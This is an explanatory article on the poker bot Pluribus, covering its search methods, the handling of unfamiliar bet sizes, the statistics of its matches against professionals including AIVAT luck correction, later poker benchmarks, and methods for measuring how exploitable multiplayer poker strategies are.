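Two-player games may no longer require a choice between safety and performance. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) note in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that a safe search often has infinitely many solutions, sometimes including the unimproved blueprint. Their method assumes that the opponent enters the searched part of the game with each holding at least a tiny fraction of the time, in proportion to the blueprint, so the solver must play well against all those holdings. In Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel and Liar's dice, the method performed about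 as well as unsafe search while remaining safe, and in some cases it was less than half as exploitable as ordinary safe search. Unsafe search again did well with poor blueprints and got worse as the blueprints improved. Kubíček and colleagues leave Texas hold'em to future work.

A player can exploit an unsafe search by reaching the searched part of the game with different hands from those the search assumes, as player 1 does by selling every heads. In poker, a player could call before the flop with hands that Pluribus assumes everyone would fold. On flops that suit those hands, Pluribus would underestimate how often it is beaten.

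### Playing the final strategy

The two-player convergence theorem for CFR covers only the average strategy, but during search Pluribus plays the strategy from the solver's final pass. The average retains some of the bad actions that the solver tried early on. If the solver always chose an action in the first 100 of 1,000 passes and never afterward, that action would still have a probability of about 1% in the linearly weighted average, but zero in the final strategy.

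Gibson's three-player results and experience with other bots suggest that this helps. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a similar step in the heads-up bot Claudico, which rounded small action probabilities down to zero. Such rounding had consistently improved poker programs, and a moderate amount also reduced the exploitability of one limit hold'em bot.

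However, the final strategy may play a hand the same way every time when it should mix, just as a learner that cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors may stop on Rock. Brown and Sandholm accept that this could make Pluribus more exploitable. They argue that the final strategy is too unpredictable for opponents to exploit in practice, but report no measurement. Random sampling during the search probably helps, because two searches of the same situation can end on different strategies.

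Pluribus still uses the average strategy to update its estimates of which hands each player might hold, including how its own hand looks to opponents. If the average strategy bluffs with a certain hand 5% of the time and the final strategy never does, Pluribus overestimates how often it seems to be bluffing. Opponents who noticed this could fold to its bets more often.

### Unexpected bet sizes

Opponents can also choose bet sizes that the blueprint doesn't include. Early no-limit bots replaced an unfamiliar bet with the closest size they knew, a method described in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*. This is called action translation. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, showed that such methods were highly exploitable and proposed the pseudo-harmonic mapping. If a bet of x lies between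 known sizes A and B, all measured as fractions of the pot, the bot treats it as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

and otherwise as B. For a bet of 0.75 pot between 0.5 and 1, this gives (0.25 × 1.5)/(0.5 × 1.75) = 3/7. The bot responds as if to a half-pot bet three times in seven, and as if to a full-pot bet four times in seven.

The formula comes from simplified poker games, and a bluffing example shows why the answer isn't one half. A player who bets x times the pot with a worthless hand wins the pot if the opponent folds and loses the bet if the opponent calls. These bluffs break even when the opponent calls with probability 1/(1 + x), which is 2/3 for a half-pot bet, 4/7 for a 0.75-pot bet and 1/2 for a full-pot bet. The mapping treats a 0.75-pot bet as a half-pot bet with probability 3/7 and as a full-pot bet with probability 4/7, so the bot calls with probability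 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7, which is the break-even probability for that bet.

Even a good mapping leaves the bot with the wrong pot size. Ganzfried recounts a hand in which Claudico put in almost 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before the flop and then folded an ace and a four, although it needed to win only about a quarter of the time for a call to be profitable. Because of the mapping, it had looked up a strategy for a pot in which it had invested about 7,000. Doug Polk, one of the professionals who beat Claudico, considered such errors its biggest weakness, and Ganzfried warns that they become costly against people who deliberately provoke them. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) measured how costly they can be for a heads-up bot whose strategy covered only pot-sized and all-in bets. With only those bets allowed, a best response won 90 mbb/game from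 the bot. With other bet sizes available, a simple exploiting program won 2,403 mbb/game when the bot used a fixed mapping and 1,981 when it used a randomized one.

Adding the bet to the model and searching again avoids most of this damage. In 2017 experiments, Brown and Sandholm tested a two-player bot whose model had no 0.75-pot bet. With the pseudo-harmonic mapping, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb/game. Unsafe search from just before the bet, which resembles what Pluribus does, reduced it to 148, and the best of the other methods reduced it to 119. The test game was small, and unsafe search has no guarantee here either.

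From the flop onward, Pluribus always searches again after an unfamiliar bet size. Before the flop, it does so only if the raise is more than $100 from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain in the hand. Otherwise, it treats the raise as a nearby size in the blueprint. All six players are still in when the first player acts before the flop, so Pluribus maps any unfamiliar raise from that seat to a known size, however far apart they are. An opponent could look for sizes between the known ones that make Pluribus fold or call too often. The blueprint includes many preflop sizes, which probably keeps these errors small.

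Searching on the flop doesn't completely remove the effect of an earlier unfamiliar bet. If no betting sequence in the blueprint matches a position at the depth limit, Pluribus uses the values of the closest sequence in the blueprint.

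## Testing the bot against professional players

Nobody could calculate how much the shortcuts in training and search weakened Pluribus, so Brown and Sandholm tested it against professionals. In one experiment, a single copy of Pluribus played five professionals, and in the other, a single professional played five copies. Pluribus lost chips in the first experiment, but after a correction for luck, it came out ahead in both.

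### One copy against five professionals

Thirteen volunteers took part in the first experiment: Anthony Gregg, Daniel McAulay, Dong Kim, Greg Merson, Jacob Toole, Jason Les, Jimmy Chou, Linus Loeliger, Michael Gagliano, Nicholas Petrangelo, Sean Ruane, Seth Davies and Trevor Savage. Each had won at least $1 million as a professional. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days, five at a time, with a random seating order each day. Play usually lasted about four hours a day.

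The players knew which opponent was Pluribus but knew each other only by aliases. The aliases never changed, so players could keep track of how each opponent played. Brown and Sandholm asked them not to try to identify each other, not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was running, and not to collude intentionally, which poker forbids. The players could take as long as they liked over a decision but could not use software to help them. They usually played several tables at once, at about 180 hands an hour for four tables.

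Facebook paid for a prize pool of $50,000, an average of $1 per hand for each human player. A player's pay per hand was

$(1 + 0.005X),

where X is the player's luck-adjusted win rate in mbb/game, limited to between −120 and 120. Pay therefore ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 a hand, and winning an extra 10 mbb/game was worth five cents a hand. Nobody could lose money. Because the pool was fixed, the group as a whole earned the same whether or not it beat Pluribus. The players learned their adjusted win rates only after the experiment.

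After the correction for luck, Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/game with a standard error of 25.0. The p-value was 0.028, so a bot that only broke even in the long run would do at least this well in about 2.8% of such experiments. Brown and Sandholm left out 13 hands played beyond the planned 10,000. Including them would have raised the win rate to 50.9 mbb/game, so those hands were worth about 33 big blinds to Pluribus. Facebook AI reports a p-value of 0.021, which fits the higher win rate, so its figure probably includes the extra hands.

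### Five copies against one professional

Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Ferguson has won six World Series of Poker events, including the 2000 Main Event. Elias holds four World Poker Tour titles, and Brown and Sandholm describe him as an elite player of six-player no-limit hold'em in particular. Both played at home on their own schedules, Elias usually at four tables at once and Ferguson at one. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better against Pluribus received another $2,000. The copies could not intentionally collude, because their strategy was fixed and they had no information about who their opponents were.

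| Player | Hands | Loss (mbb/game) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |
| Both together | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |

Brown and Sandholm designed the experiment to measure the combined result, and used two players only because one person would have taken too long to play 10,000 hands. Ferguson's loss is not statistically significant by itself. Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have lost less than Elias because of luck, skill or his cautious tendency to fold in difficult situations that were unfamiliar to him.

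The headline figures from the two experiments are not directly comparable. In one, a single bot won 47.7 mbb/game from five people, or about 9.5 from each. In the other, a single person lost 32.7 mbb/game to five bots, or about 6.5 to each.

Loeliger later played 5,000 hands in the same format, too late to be included in the paper. Many people consider him the world's best player of six-player no-limit cash games. Facebook AI reports that he lost 5 mbb/game with a standard error of 10, so he may have been slightly better or worse than break-even. The three players lost an average of 23 mbb/game, with a standard error of about 10.5 if their results are independent.

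### How AIVAT corrects for luck

Pluribus lost an average of 70 mbb/game in actual chips to the five professionals, with a standard error of 88, according to Kim and Sandholm's *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). That is $7 a hand at the stakes played. The reported win of 47.7 mbb/game comes from AIVAT, a method for measuring a player's average winnings with less noise, which Burch, Schmid and colleagues introduced in *AIVAT* (2016).

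AIVAT starts from the chips won or lost in a hand and corrects for three kinds of luck. First, if Pluribus receives a strong hand or a helpful community card, AIVAT subtracts roughly how much more those cards were worth than average ones. Second, when Pluribus chooses randomly between two actions, AIVAT corrects for which one it happened to choose. Third, AIVAT corrects for the particular hand Pluribus held by averaging the result over all the hands it could have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each of them the same way. This works because the opponents could not see Pluribus's cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had made the same bets with other cards.

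The corrections use estimates of what each action or card is worth, but the estimates don't have to be right. For an action a, the corrected result is

result − estimate for a + average estimate over all actions,

where the average uses the probabilities with which the bot chooses its actions. Suppose a bot raises half the time and folds half the time. It estimates that raising is worth 3 big blinds, when raising really earns only 2 on average. The average estimate is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

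| Action | Probability | Estimate | True average result | Average corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Fold | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Overall average | | | 1 | 1 |

The error makes raising look worse and folding look better, but the two effects cancel. They always cancel when the probabilities are known, because subtracting the estimate for the chosen action and adding back the average estimate changes nothing in the long run. AIVAT is therefore unbiased, and a player can't improve their expected score by playing to suit the method. Better estimates remove more noise. If the bot had correctly estimated that raising was worth 2, both corrected results would have averaged 1, and its choice between raising and folding would no longer have affected the score.

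Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, using rough estimates from a very small abstraction. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by slightly more than two thirds, enough to reach the same precision with a tenth of the hands. Brown and Sandholm extended the method to more players, and say it reduces variance by a factor of about nine in practice.

In the experiment with five copies of Pluribus, the researchers also replayed each hand with a sixth copy in the human's seat and subtracted its winnings from the human's. A copy playing against five identical copies must average zero, so the subtraction doesn't favour either side. If the human and the copy both folded before the flop after identical betting, the hand counted as zero. This may help explain Loeliger's small standard error, since more hands cancel for a player whose preflop decisions resemble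 the bot's.

AIVAT can't score the human players in the same way, because nobody knows how likely a person is to choose each action or what they would have done with other cards. Pluribus is also hardly involved in most hands that a person plays at a table with four other people. Brown and Sandholm therefore used a simpler correction, which subtracts the blueprint's estimate of the value of everyone's private cards. The resulting win rates range from −492.5 mbb/game for someone who played 488 hands to 229.7 for someone who played 2,509. None of the 13 win rates is more than two standard errors from zero.

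Weighted by hands played, the humans' results together amount to a loss of about 73 mbb per hand for Pluribus. Correcting only for the private cards therefore leaves Pluribus as far behind as it was in chips. The reported win depends on the other corrections, which require knowing the bot's strategy.

### Can the corrected result be trusted?

The uncorrected result is too noisy to contradict the corrected one. Its 95% confidence interval is about −242 to 102 mbb/game, which includes the corrected result of 47.7. If AIVAT removed the luck and left the rest of the variation unchanged, the two results would typically differ by about 84 mbb/game. They differed by 118, so Pluribus was unlucky, but not remarkably so.

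In *Playing the Player*, a white paper about their own poker bot, Paterson and Sanders (2025) call the result contentious because Pluribus lost chips. They wrongly describe AIVAT as a measure of how closely Pluribus followed a theoretically perfect strategy, on which it could score well while losing money. AIVAT adjusts the actual results with corrections that average zero even when the estimates behind them are poor. If Pluribus kept making bluffs that its opponents called too often, its corrected win rate would fall.

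Kim and Sandholm identify a more serious danger, which is that AIVAT is no longer unbiased if its estimates are chosen after anyone has seen the results. Using the published Pluribus hands, they fitted estimates to the data and made every player appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they could make any given player appear to have either won or lost, with a tiny p-value in both cases. They say that they know of no real evaluation that made this mistake and that the 2019 results were correct, though Sandholm also co-created Pluribus.

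Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Brown and Sandholm have not released the program. For their 2026 paper, Kim and Sandholm used only the public hands and corrected only for luck in the cards. They estimated that Pluribus lost 98, 25 or 22 mbb/game, depending on the method, with standard errors of 75 to 99. These estimates are too imprecise to confirm or refute the reported win.

### What the statistical tests establish

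A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result.

| Experiment | Calculation | 95% interval (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| Pluribus against five professionals | 47.7 ± 1.96 × 25.0 | about −1 to 97 |
| Five copies against Elias and Ferguson | 32.7 ± 1.96 × 14.9 | about 3 to 62 |

The first interval includes zero, but Brown and Sandholm call the result statistically significant at the 95% level because they used a one-tailed test. This checks only for a win by Pluribus and puts the whole 5% allowance for error on that side, so the result needs to be 1.645 standard errors above zero, or 41 mbb/game. A two-tailed test also allows for a loss and requires 49 mbb/game. The reported 47.7 mbb/game falls between the two thresholds, with a two-tailed p-value of about 0.056.

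A one-tailed test is reasonable when researchers decide in advance to ask whether a bot is profitable. Combining the two experiments also strengthens the evidence. Their results are 1.9 and 2.2 standard errors above zero, which with equal weight gives a combined result of (1.9 + 2.2)/√2 = 2.9. A bot that only broke even in both formats would do at least that well about once in 500 attempts.

The tests support the claim that Pluribus was profitable on average against these groups of players. They give only a rough estimate of its advantage, which in the first format could be a few mbb/game or close to 100. They also don't show that it would beat each professional individually. The calculations treat all hands as independent samples of the same contest, which Brown and Sandholm acknowledge may not be exactly true if people change how they play.

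### How many hands it takes to notice an edge

Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of hands gives the standard deviation of a single hand. After AIVAT, this is 25 × √10,000 = 2,500 mbb. If s is the standard deviation and e is the edge, the edge equals two standard errors after

n = (2s/e)² hands.

| How results are measured | Standard deviation per hand (mbb) | Hands needed for an edge of 50 mbb/game |
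|---|---|---|
| With AIVAT | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| In chips, if AIVAT reduces variance ninefold | 7,500 | 90,000 |
| In chips, from the actual standard error of 88 | 8,800 | about 124,000 |

The experiment was therefore just long enough to detect a win rate that professionals consider very high. A bot with a true edge of 50 would still have only about an even chance of finishing two standard errors ahead, because its measured result is as likely to be below 50 as above it. To have an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-tailed test, the experiment would need about 20,000 hands with AIVAT or 243,000 without it.

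Professionals can measure whether a new approach works against Pluribus only by the chips they win or lose. Playing 124,000 hands at 180 an hour takes almost 700 hours, or more than 170 days of four hours each. Larger weaknesses are much easier to detect, and an edge of 500 mbb/game would reach two standard errors in about 1,200 hands. Players can also notice a particular mistake before their overall results improve, as Doug Polk did with the bet sizes that confused Claudico.

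### The claim that Pluribus is superhuman

Scientific American's *Humans Fold* quotes Noam Brown as saying that the bot "was making a lot of money" when it played humans, which is true only of its winnings after adjusting for luck. Brown called its performance superhuman. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved, called it "certainly a notable milestone". He said that two-player techniques already worked fairly well with three players, but that it had not been clear whether they could reach the highest professional level.

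The professionals who played Pluribus were impressed. Ferguson called it "a very hard opponent to play against" and said it was difficult to work out what cards it held. He also praised its value bets on the river, which get weaker hands to call when Pluribus is only slightly ahead. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions at random, which he said most people can't do consistently. Gagliano saw "several plays that humans simply are not making at all", particularly in its bet sizes. Facebook AI collected these comments for its announcement, so they may not represent the whole group. They also describe what Pluribus was like to play against, and don't show that nobody could find a way to beat it.

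The players had limited time to look for a weakness in the bot's strategy. Facebook AI considers the matches long enough for people to adapt, and the players knew which opponent was the bot. But five of the 13 filled 70% of the human seats, and seven played fewer than 2,600 hands each. Every player also had to watch four other people at the table. Elias, Ferguson and Loeliger had a better opportunity because all their opponents used the same fixed strategy, but they played only 5,000 hands each. Their losses don't establish an upper limit on what a better-prepared opponent could win.

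Pluribus also played under narrower conditions than a professional usually faces. Stacks returned to 100 big blinds after every hand, whereas in a cash game they grow and shrink. Players normally join with 100 big blinds, so the matches tested the most common situation, but they don't show how well Pluribus would play with much deeper or shallower stacks. The matches also had no rake, the fee that a casino or website takes from the pot.

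Paterson and Sanders object that the professionals risked none of their own money, which can encourage reckless play. The payment formula partly offset this, because each additional mbb/game raised a player's pay, up to the limit of 120. The $2,000 bonus in the other experiment might have encouraged whoever was behind to gamble, but neither player knew the other's score, and the correction for luck made gambling less useful.

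The changing line-ups make it harder to compare Pluribus with the best human. Its 47.7 mbb/game is an average over many combinations of opponents, and it could have won most of that from the weaker players or from mistakes they made against each other. Some professionals may have won more than Pluribus at the same tables. The professional who played the most hands won 141.8 mbb/game after the simpler correction, but with a standard error of 85.8. The $1 million that each player had won is also an imperfect measure of skill at this game, because it can include tournament winnings.

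The evidence supports calling the bot "superhuman", though not by a wide margin, if the word means profitable against groups of elite professionals under these conditions. The evidence is weaker if it means better than every human, since Loeliger's result is compatible with the possibility that he breaks even or wins slightly against the bot.

### Later tests at six-player tables

Most poker tests since 2025 have used language models, usually in heads-up games. *Game Arena* (2026) ran 900,000 hands between ten models, with each model playing 180,000, and showed both players' cards after every hand to help them learn about each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 28 models at the heads-up game. Researchers can test heads-up bots against a strong standard opponent, as Provost and colleagues did with GTO Wizard AI, but multiplayer games have no equivalent. *SpinGPT*, which covers a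 three-player tournament format, reports a match against the heads-up bot Slumbot because the researchers knew of no strong three-player opponent.

In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), six language models played each other for 5,000 hands, split across ten tables. Gemini-3-flash finished first with 318 mbb/game, ahead of Grok-4.1-fast with 279 and GPT-5-mini with 222. Gemini-3-flash's results varied enough between tables to give its average a standard error of about 134, so luck could easily explain the order of the top three. No humans or strong poker bots took part, so a high win rate may mainly reflect how badly the other models played.

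Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, trained a small language model to predict how the strategic situation is changing, including how its opponents are adapting, and to adjust its play accordingly. Over 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em, it won 158 mbb/game. A bot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning won 56 and a CFR bot won 12, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B lost. Those three models were already old in 2026, and Xia and colleagues give few details of the CFR bot's strength and no error bars for their main results. If results varied as much from hand to hand as they did for Pluribus, the standard error would be 88 mbb/game, and even a win rate of 158 would not be clearly above zero. In another test, the model played five copies of itself and won 15 mbb/game, although the true average must be zero.

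Paterson and Sanders tested Patrick, an adaptive bot that classifies opponents by how they play and looks for habits it can exploit. In January and February 2023, it played 64,267 hands for real money against 7,159 people at an online site, with blinds of one and two cents. It won 138 mbb/game before rake and 37 after rake and a partial refund, for a total profit of $47.81. The average player lost 130 mbb/game after rake.

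Paterson and Sanders put the margin of error at about 20 mbb/game. If results varied as much from hand to hand as they did in the Pluribus match, it would be about 68 mbb/game. The win before rake is therefore convincing, but the final profit could be luck. The opponents were far weaker than the professionals who faced Pluribus. Paterson and Sanders also do not say clearly how many players sat at each table. The trial shows that an adaptive bot can beat small-stakes players, but not whether it could outperform a fixed strategy against experts.

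None of these later tests had a bot play professionals at a six-player table, and no public match appears to have replaced the 2019 experiments. Kim and Sandholm were still using the same 10,000 hands in 2026. Brown told Scientific American in 2019 that his team would "close the books on poker" because six-player play was the final milestone.

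## Measuring what opponents could win from the strategy

None of the three professionals who faced five copies of Pluribus finished ahead after the correction for luck, but each played only 5,000 hands. A more direct test is to freeze a bot's strategy and search for the strategy that earns the most against it. Researchers can find that strategy exactly in small games, but in large games they can only show that an opponent could win at least a certain amount.

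### Reasons to suspect a weakness

Calling Pluribus exploitable can mean that one player could win a lot from five copies of it (a large deviation gain) or that one copy could lose a lot to five unfamiliar opponents (a large vulnerability). Brown and Sandholm seem to mean deviation gain when they accept that playing the solver's final strategy could make Pluribus more exploitable. MacQueen and Wright warn that self-play can produce vulnerable strategies, because new opponents may behave very differently from the copies a program trained with. Their example is DORA, a program for the seven-player board game Diplomacy, which did well against copies of itself but poorly against human-like opponents.

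Neither pair of researchers estimates how large the weakness might be in Pluribus. There is reason to suspect one because convergence isn't guaranteed with six players, and because the bot's training and search take shortcuts. Any of these could leave openings that five copies of the same bot would never use against each other.

There are also precedents in Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, where people learned to beat programs that had first beaten them. Like Pluribus, those programs were trained with methods that were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Dota 2 has ten players, but Brown and Sandholm treat it as a two-player zero-sum game because the five players on each team share an objective and can communicate freely.

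The comparison has limits. Brown and Sandholm point out that CFR, unlike the methods used for Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, works out what would have happened if a player had chosen each of the other available actions. If one of those actions would beat the current strategy, training tends to reveal it. This helps only with actions included in the abstraction and situations that come up in self-play.

### Exact best responses in small games

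Once the other players' strategies are fixed, their choices are random events with known probabilities, like the deal of the cards. Finding a best response is then a single-player problem, which a program can solve by working backwards from the ends of the hands. At each information set, it weights the possible hidden cards by how likely they are given the actions so far, computes what each action would earn if followed by the best play, and keeps the action that earns the most.

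Two-player Kuhn poker, with its three cards and one-chip bets, provides a short example. Suppose the first player always bets a king, never bets a queen and bets a jack half the time. The second player holds a queen and faces a bet. The bet comes from a king two thirds of the time and from a jack one third of the time. Calling costs one chip and wins the three chips in the pot against a jack, so from that point it earns

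1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 of a chip,

while folding earns nothing. The best response is to call. The second player holds a queen in a third of hands and then faces a bet three quarters of the time, so calling is worth 1/3 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 of a chip per hand more than folding. If the first player bluffed with only a third of jacks, calling and folding would earn the same.

To measure the deviation gain in a three-player game, a program does this calculation once for each player, holding the other two players' strategies fixed. Checking whether a profile is close to equilibrium is therefore much easier than finding an equilibrium. Vulnerability is harder to compute because two opponents can change their strategies at the same time, and the most damaging strategy for each depends on what the other does.

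Even the easier calculation has to go through the whole game, and multiplayer hold'em is too large for that. Abou Risk and Szafron would have needed a separate CFR run for each player to compute best responses to their three-player limit bots. Each run would have taken months, even in a coarse abstraction.

### Local best response in large games

Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling devised local best response, the test that DeepStack passed and Slumbot failed, for games where it is impossible to calculate exactly how much an opponent could win. In the test, an exploiter applies Bayes' rule to the bot's action probabilities to track which cards the bot is likely to hold. It then compares its possible actions, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards.

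Suppose the pot is P and the exploiter considers a bet of b. The bot folds with probability f. If the bot calls, the exploiter wins the hand with probability w. The bet is then worth

f·P + (1 − f)·[w(P + b) − (1 − w)b].

An exploiter can check or bet 10 big blinds into a pot of 10. If the bot folds to the bet 60% of the time, and the exploiter wins 25% of the time after a call, betting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 big blinds. If the exploiter would win 40% of the time by checking to the end, checking is worth 4. The exploiter therefore bets and repeats the calculation at its next turn.

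Lisý and Bowling found that strong heads-up programs of the time, built on abstractions, lost more than 3,000 mbb/game to this simple procedure, about four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. These programs had done well against other bots, which did not target their particular weaknesses.

The result is only a lower bound, because a best response earns at least as much as any other strategy and could earn much more. For example, a local best response would not give up chips on the flop to set up a larger win on the river.

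The bound also depends on which actions the exploiter is allowed to take. For example, the heads-up bot trained only on pot-sized and all-in bets lost far more once its opponent could use other sizes. A tester who allowed only those two bet sizes would have greatly underestimated how exploitable the bot was.

### Training an opponent against a frozen bot

Another method, which takes more computation, is to train a new program by reinforcement learning to win as much as it can against a frozen copy of the bot. The new program doesn't need to know the bot's probabilities, and it can learn plans that span several betting rounds. But training may stop at a mediocre strategy, so this method also gives only a lower bound on what an opponent could win. If the trained program fails to win, the bot may be hard to beat, or the training may have been too short or badly designed.

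Luck can make even an estimated lower bound too high. Suppose a tester trains 20 opponents that would all break even in the long run, and measures each one's win rate with a standard error of 25 mbb/game. On average, the luckiest will appear to win about 47 mbb/game. The tester therefore has to choose the best opponent and then measure its win rate again on new hands.

The Go program KataGo shows how much such a search can reveal. KataGo learned mainly by self-play and is much stronger than any human player. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. It was not good at Go in general, but it led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treated as safe until the opponent captured it. Human experts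 learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer.

In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three ways to defend a Go program, including further training against such attacks. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all the defended programs.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden cards, so it should be a favourable case for self-play. Yet KataGo's record against strong players did not reveal the weakness, because strong players do not normally play in the way that exposes it. A long winning record therefore cannot rule out a large weakness. This doesn't show that Pluribus has a weakness of similar size, since KataGo relies on a neural network that misevaluates one type of position, while Pluribus computes a new strategy in each betting round after the flop.

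### Deviation gains in three-player Leduc poker

Three-player Leduc poker is small enough that exact best responses can be computed, and it still has some features of hold'em. The deck has eight cards, in four ranks and two suits. Each player antes one chip and receives one card, and a community card appears before the second of two betting rounds. Bets are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets per round, so a player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand.

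Researchers have reported very different results for CFR in this game.

| Source | Training | Largest deviation gain (antes per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Abou Risk and Szafron | CFR, 100 million passes | 0.130 |
| MacQueen and Wright | CFR, 10,000 passes, 30 runs | 0.017 |
| MacQueen and Wright | CFR+, 1,000 passes, 900 runs | 0.013 |

In the 2010 experiment, the player in the first seat could gain 0.119 by switching strategy, the second 0.130 and the third 0.111. Abou Risk and Szafron concluded that CFR had not found an approximate equilibrium. Other researchers accepted this for years, and Ganzfried (2020), in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, still cited Leduc as a game in which CFR does not converge to an approximate equilibrium.

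MacQueen and Wright do not explain why their figures are so much lower. The difference in how the two groups computed best responses cannot be the reason. MacQueen and Wright used linear programming, which is exact, while Abou Risk and Szafron used CFR, which is approximate. An approximate best response never earns more than an exact one, so an exact method would have left the 2010 figure of 0.130 unchanged or raised it. Luck in the cards cannot explain the gap either, because Abou Risk and Szafron calculated the players' winnings over the whole game tree.

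The trained strategies must therefore have been different. An unlucky starting point is a possible but unlikely cause. MacQueen and Wright started each of their 30 CFR runs from different random values, and every run ended at 0.017 or less. If one run in ten went as badly as the run in 2010, the chance of seeing no such run in 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

The 2010 run also made 10,000 times as many passes. More training would normally help, but with three players CFR can get worse after a good start, as it did in a five-card version of Kuhn poker described below. A sampled version of CFR would also need many more passes than one that goes through the whole tree. One of the programs may also have contained an error or implemented the rules slightly differently. The 2010 figure has no confirmed explanation, but the 2023 result deserves more weight because it comes from many runs with exact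 best responses, and because MacQueen and Wright used a public implementation and published their own code.

If the later figures are right, adding a third player did little harm in this game. A gain of 0.017 antes is 8.5 thousandths of a first-round bet, whereas merging jacks with queens during training in two-player Leduc made the first player exploitable for 69 to 349 thousandths. The three-player experiments used the full game, with no merged hands, missing bet sizes or search during play. The comparison is rough because the two games have different decks and merging two of only three ranks is a drastic simplification. Still, it suggests that the shortcuts in Pluribus may be a bigger source of exploitability than the lack of a theoretical guarantee for games with more than two players.

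MacQueen and Wright also measured a limited form of vulnerability by having strategies from separate CFR+ runs play each other. Their reported bounds, which come from splitting the game approximately into two-player contests, imply that the largest loss in a group of 30 strategies was typically about 0.01 antes per hand. A strategy could thus earn almost as much against opponents it had not trained with. But those opponents had all learned with the same algorithm, so the measurement does not cover opponents who play in unfamiliar ways or deliberately try to make the bot lose.

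### Equilibrium solvers in three-player Kuhn poker

Three-player Kuhn poker, which allows only one bet of one chip, is even smaller. In the standard four-card version, Abou Risk and Szafron found that after 100 million passes of CFR, no player could gain more than 0.0045 antes per hand by switching strategies.

In *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) tries to find equilibria in this game without self-play by writing the definition of equilibrium as a system of equations. Each sequence of actions a player could take has one variable for its probability and another that can be positive only if the sequence is a mistake. The product of the two must be zero, so a player never uses a sequence that costs chips. With three players, the equations for expected winnings also multiply the probabilities of two opponents,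 so linear programming no longer works. Ganzfried instead uses Gurobi, a general-purpose solver that divides the possible values into smaller and smaller ranges and discards those that cannot contain a solution.

This method took 2.47 seconds to solve a reduced version of the four-card game, from which Ganzfried had removed some clearly bad actions, such as folding an ace or calling a bet with a jack. On the full game, the solver found no solution in 24 hours. The only other method that worked, from the software package Gambit, follows a path of strategies in which players make fewer and fewer mistakes. It took 43 seconds on the reduced game and 2 minutes 34 seconds on the full one.

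The two methods found different equilibria of the reduced game. In Ganzfried's solution, the first player loses 0.0208 antes per hand and the third wins 0.0417. In Gambit's, the first player loses 0.0276 and the third wins 0.0484. No player can gain by changing strategy alone in Ganzfried's solution, and a player can gain almost nothing that way in Gambit's, but the players' earnings depend on which solution they use. A deviation gain of zero is therefore not enough to predict how much a player will earn.

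The solver could solve the full game once its variables had upper limits derived from the game's rules. In Kuhn poker, a player can lose at most 2 chips and win at most 4, so no mistake can reduce a player's payoff by more than 6 chips. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) derives limits of this kind and tests them in eight combinations. With each combination, the solver solved the full four-card game in between 0.64 and 16.3 seconds, while without limits it found no solution in 300 seconds. Tighter limits did not always make the solver faster.

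With five or six cards, the game is beyond any known exact solver. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) compares three approximate methods on these versions. Two of them are the self-play methods CFR and fictitious play. The new method, projected exploitability descent, tries to reduce the players' incentives to switch directly:

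1. Compute every player's best response to the current profile.
2. Add up how much each player could gain by switching to it.
3. Change all the strategies slightly in the direction that most reduces this sum.
4. If the result is not a valid set of probabilities, move to the nearest one that is.

The method minimizes the sum of the gains because the largest single gain changes too abruptly to guide the search. In the five-card game, this lowered the largest gain to 0.0016 after 20,000 steps, while minimizing the largest gain directly lowered it only to 0.0236.

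| Version of three-player Kuhn poker | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four cards, bad actions removed | Quadratic program | Solved in 2.47 seconds |
| Four cards, bad actions removed | Gambit's path-following method | Close approximation in 43 seconds |
| Four cards, full game | Quadratic program without limits | No solution in 24 hours |
| Four cards, full game | Gambit's path-following method | Approximation in 2 minutes 34 seconds |
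| Four cards, full game | Quadratic program with limits | Solved in 0.64 to 16.3 seconds |
| Five cards | Projected exploitability descent | Largest gain 0.0016; fictitious play similar, CFR worse |
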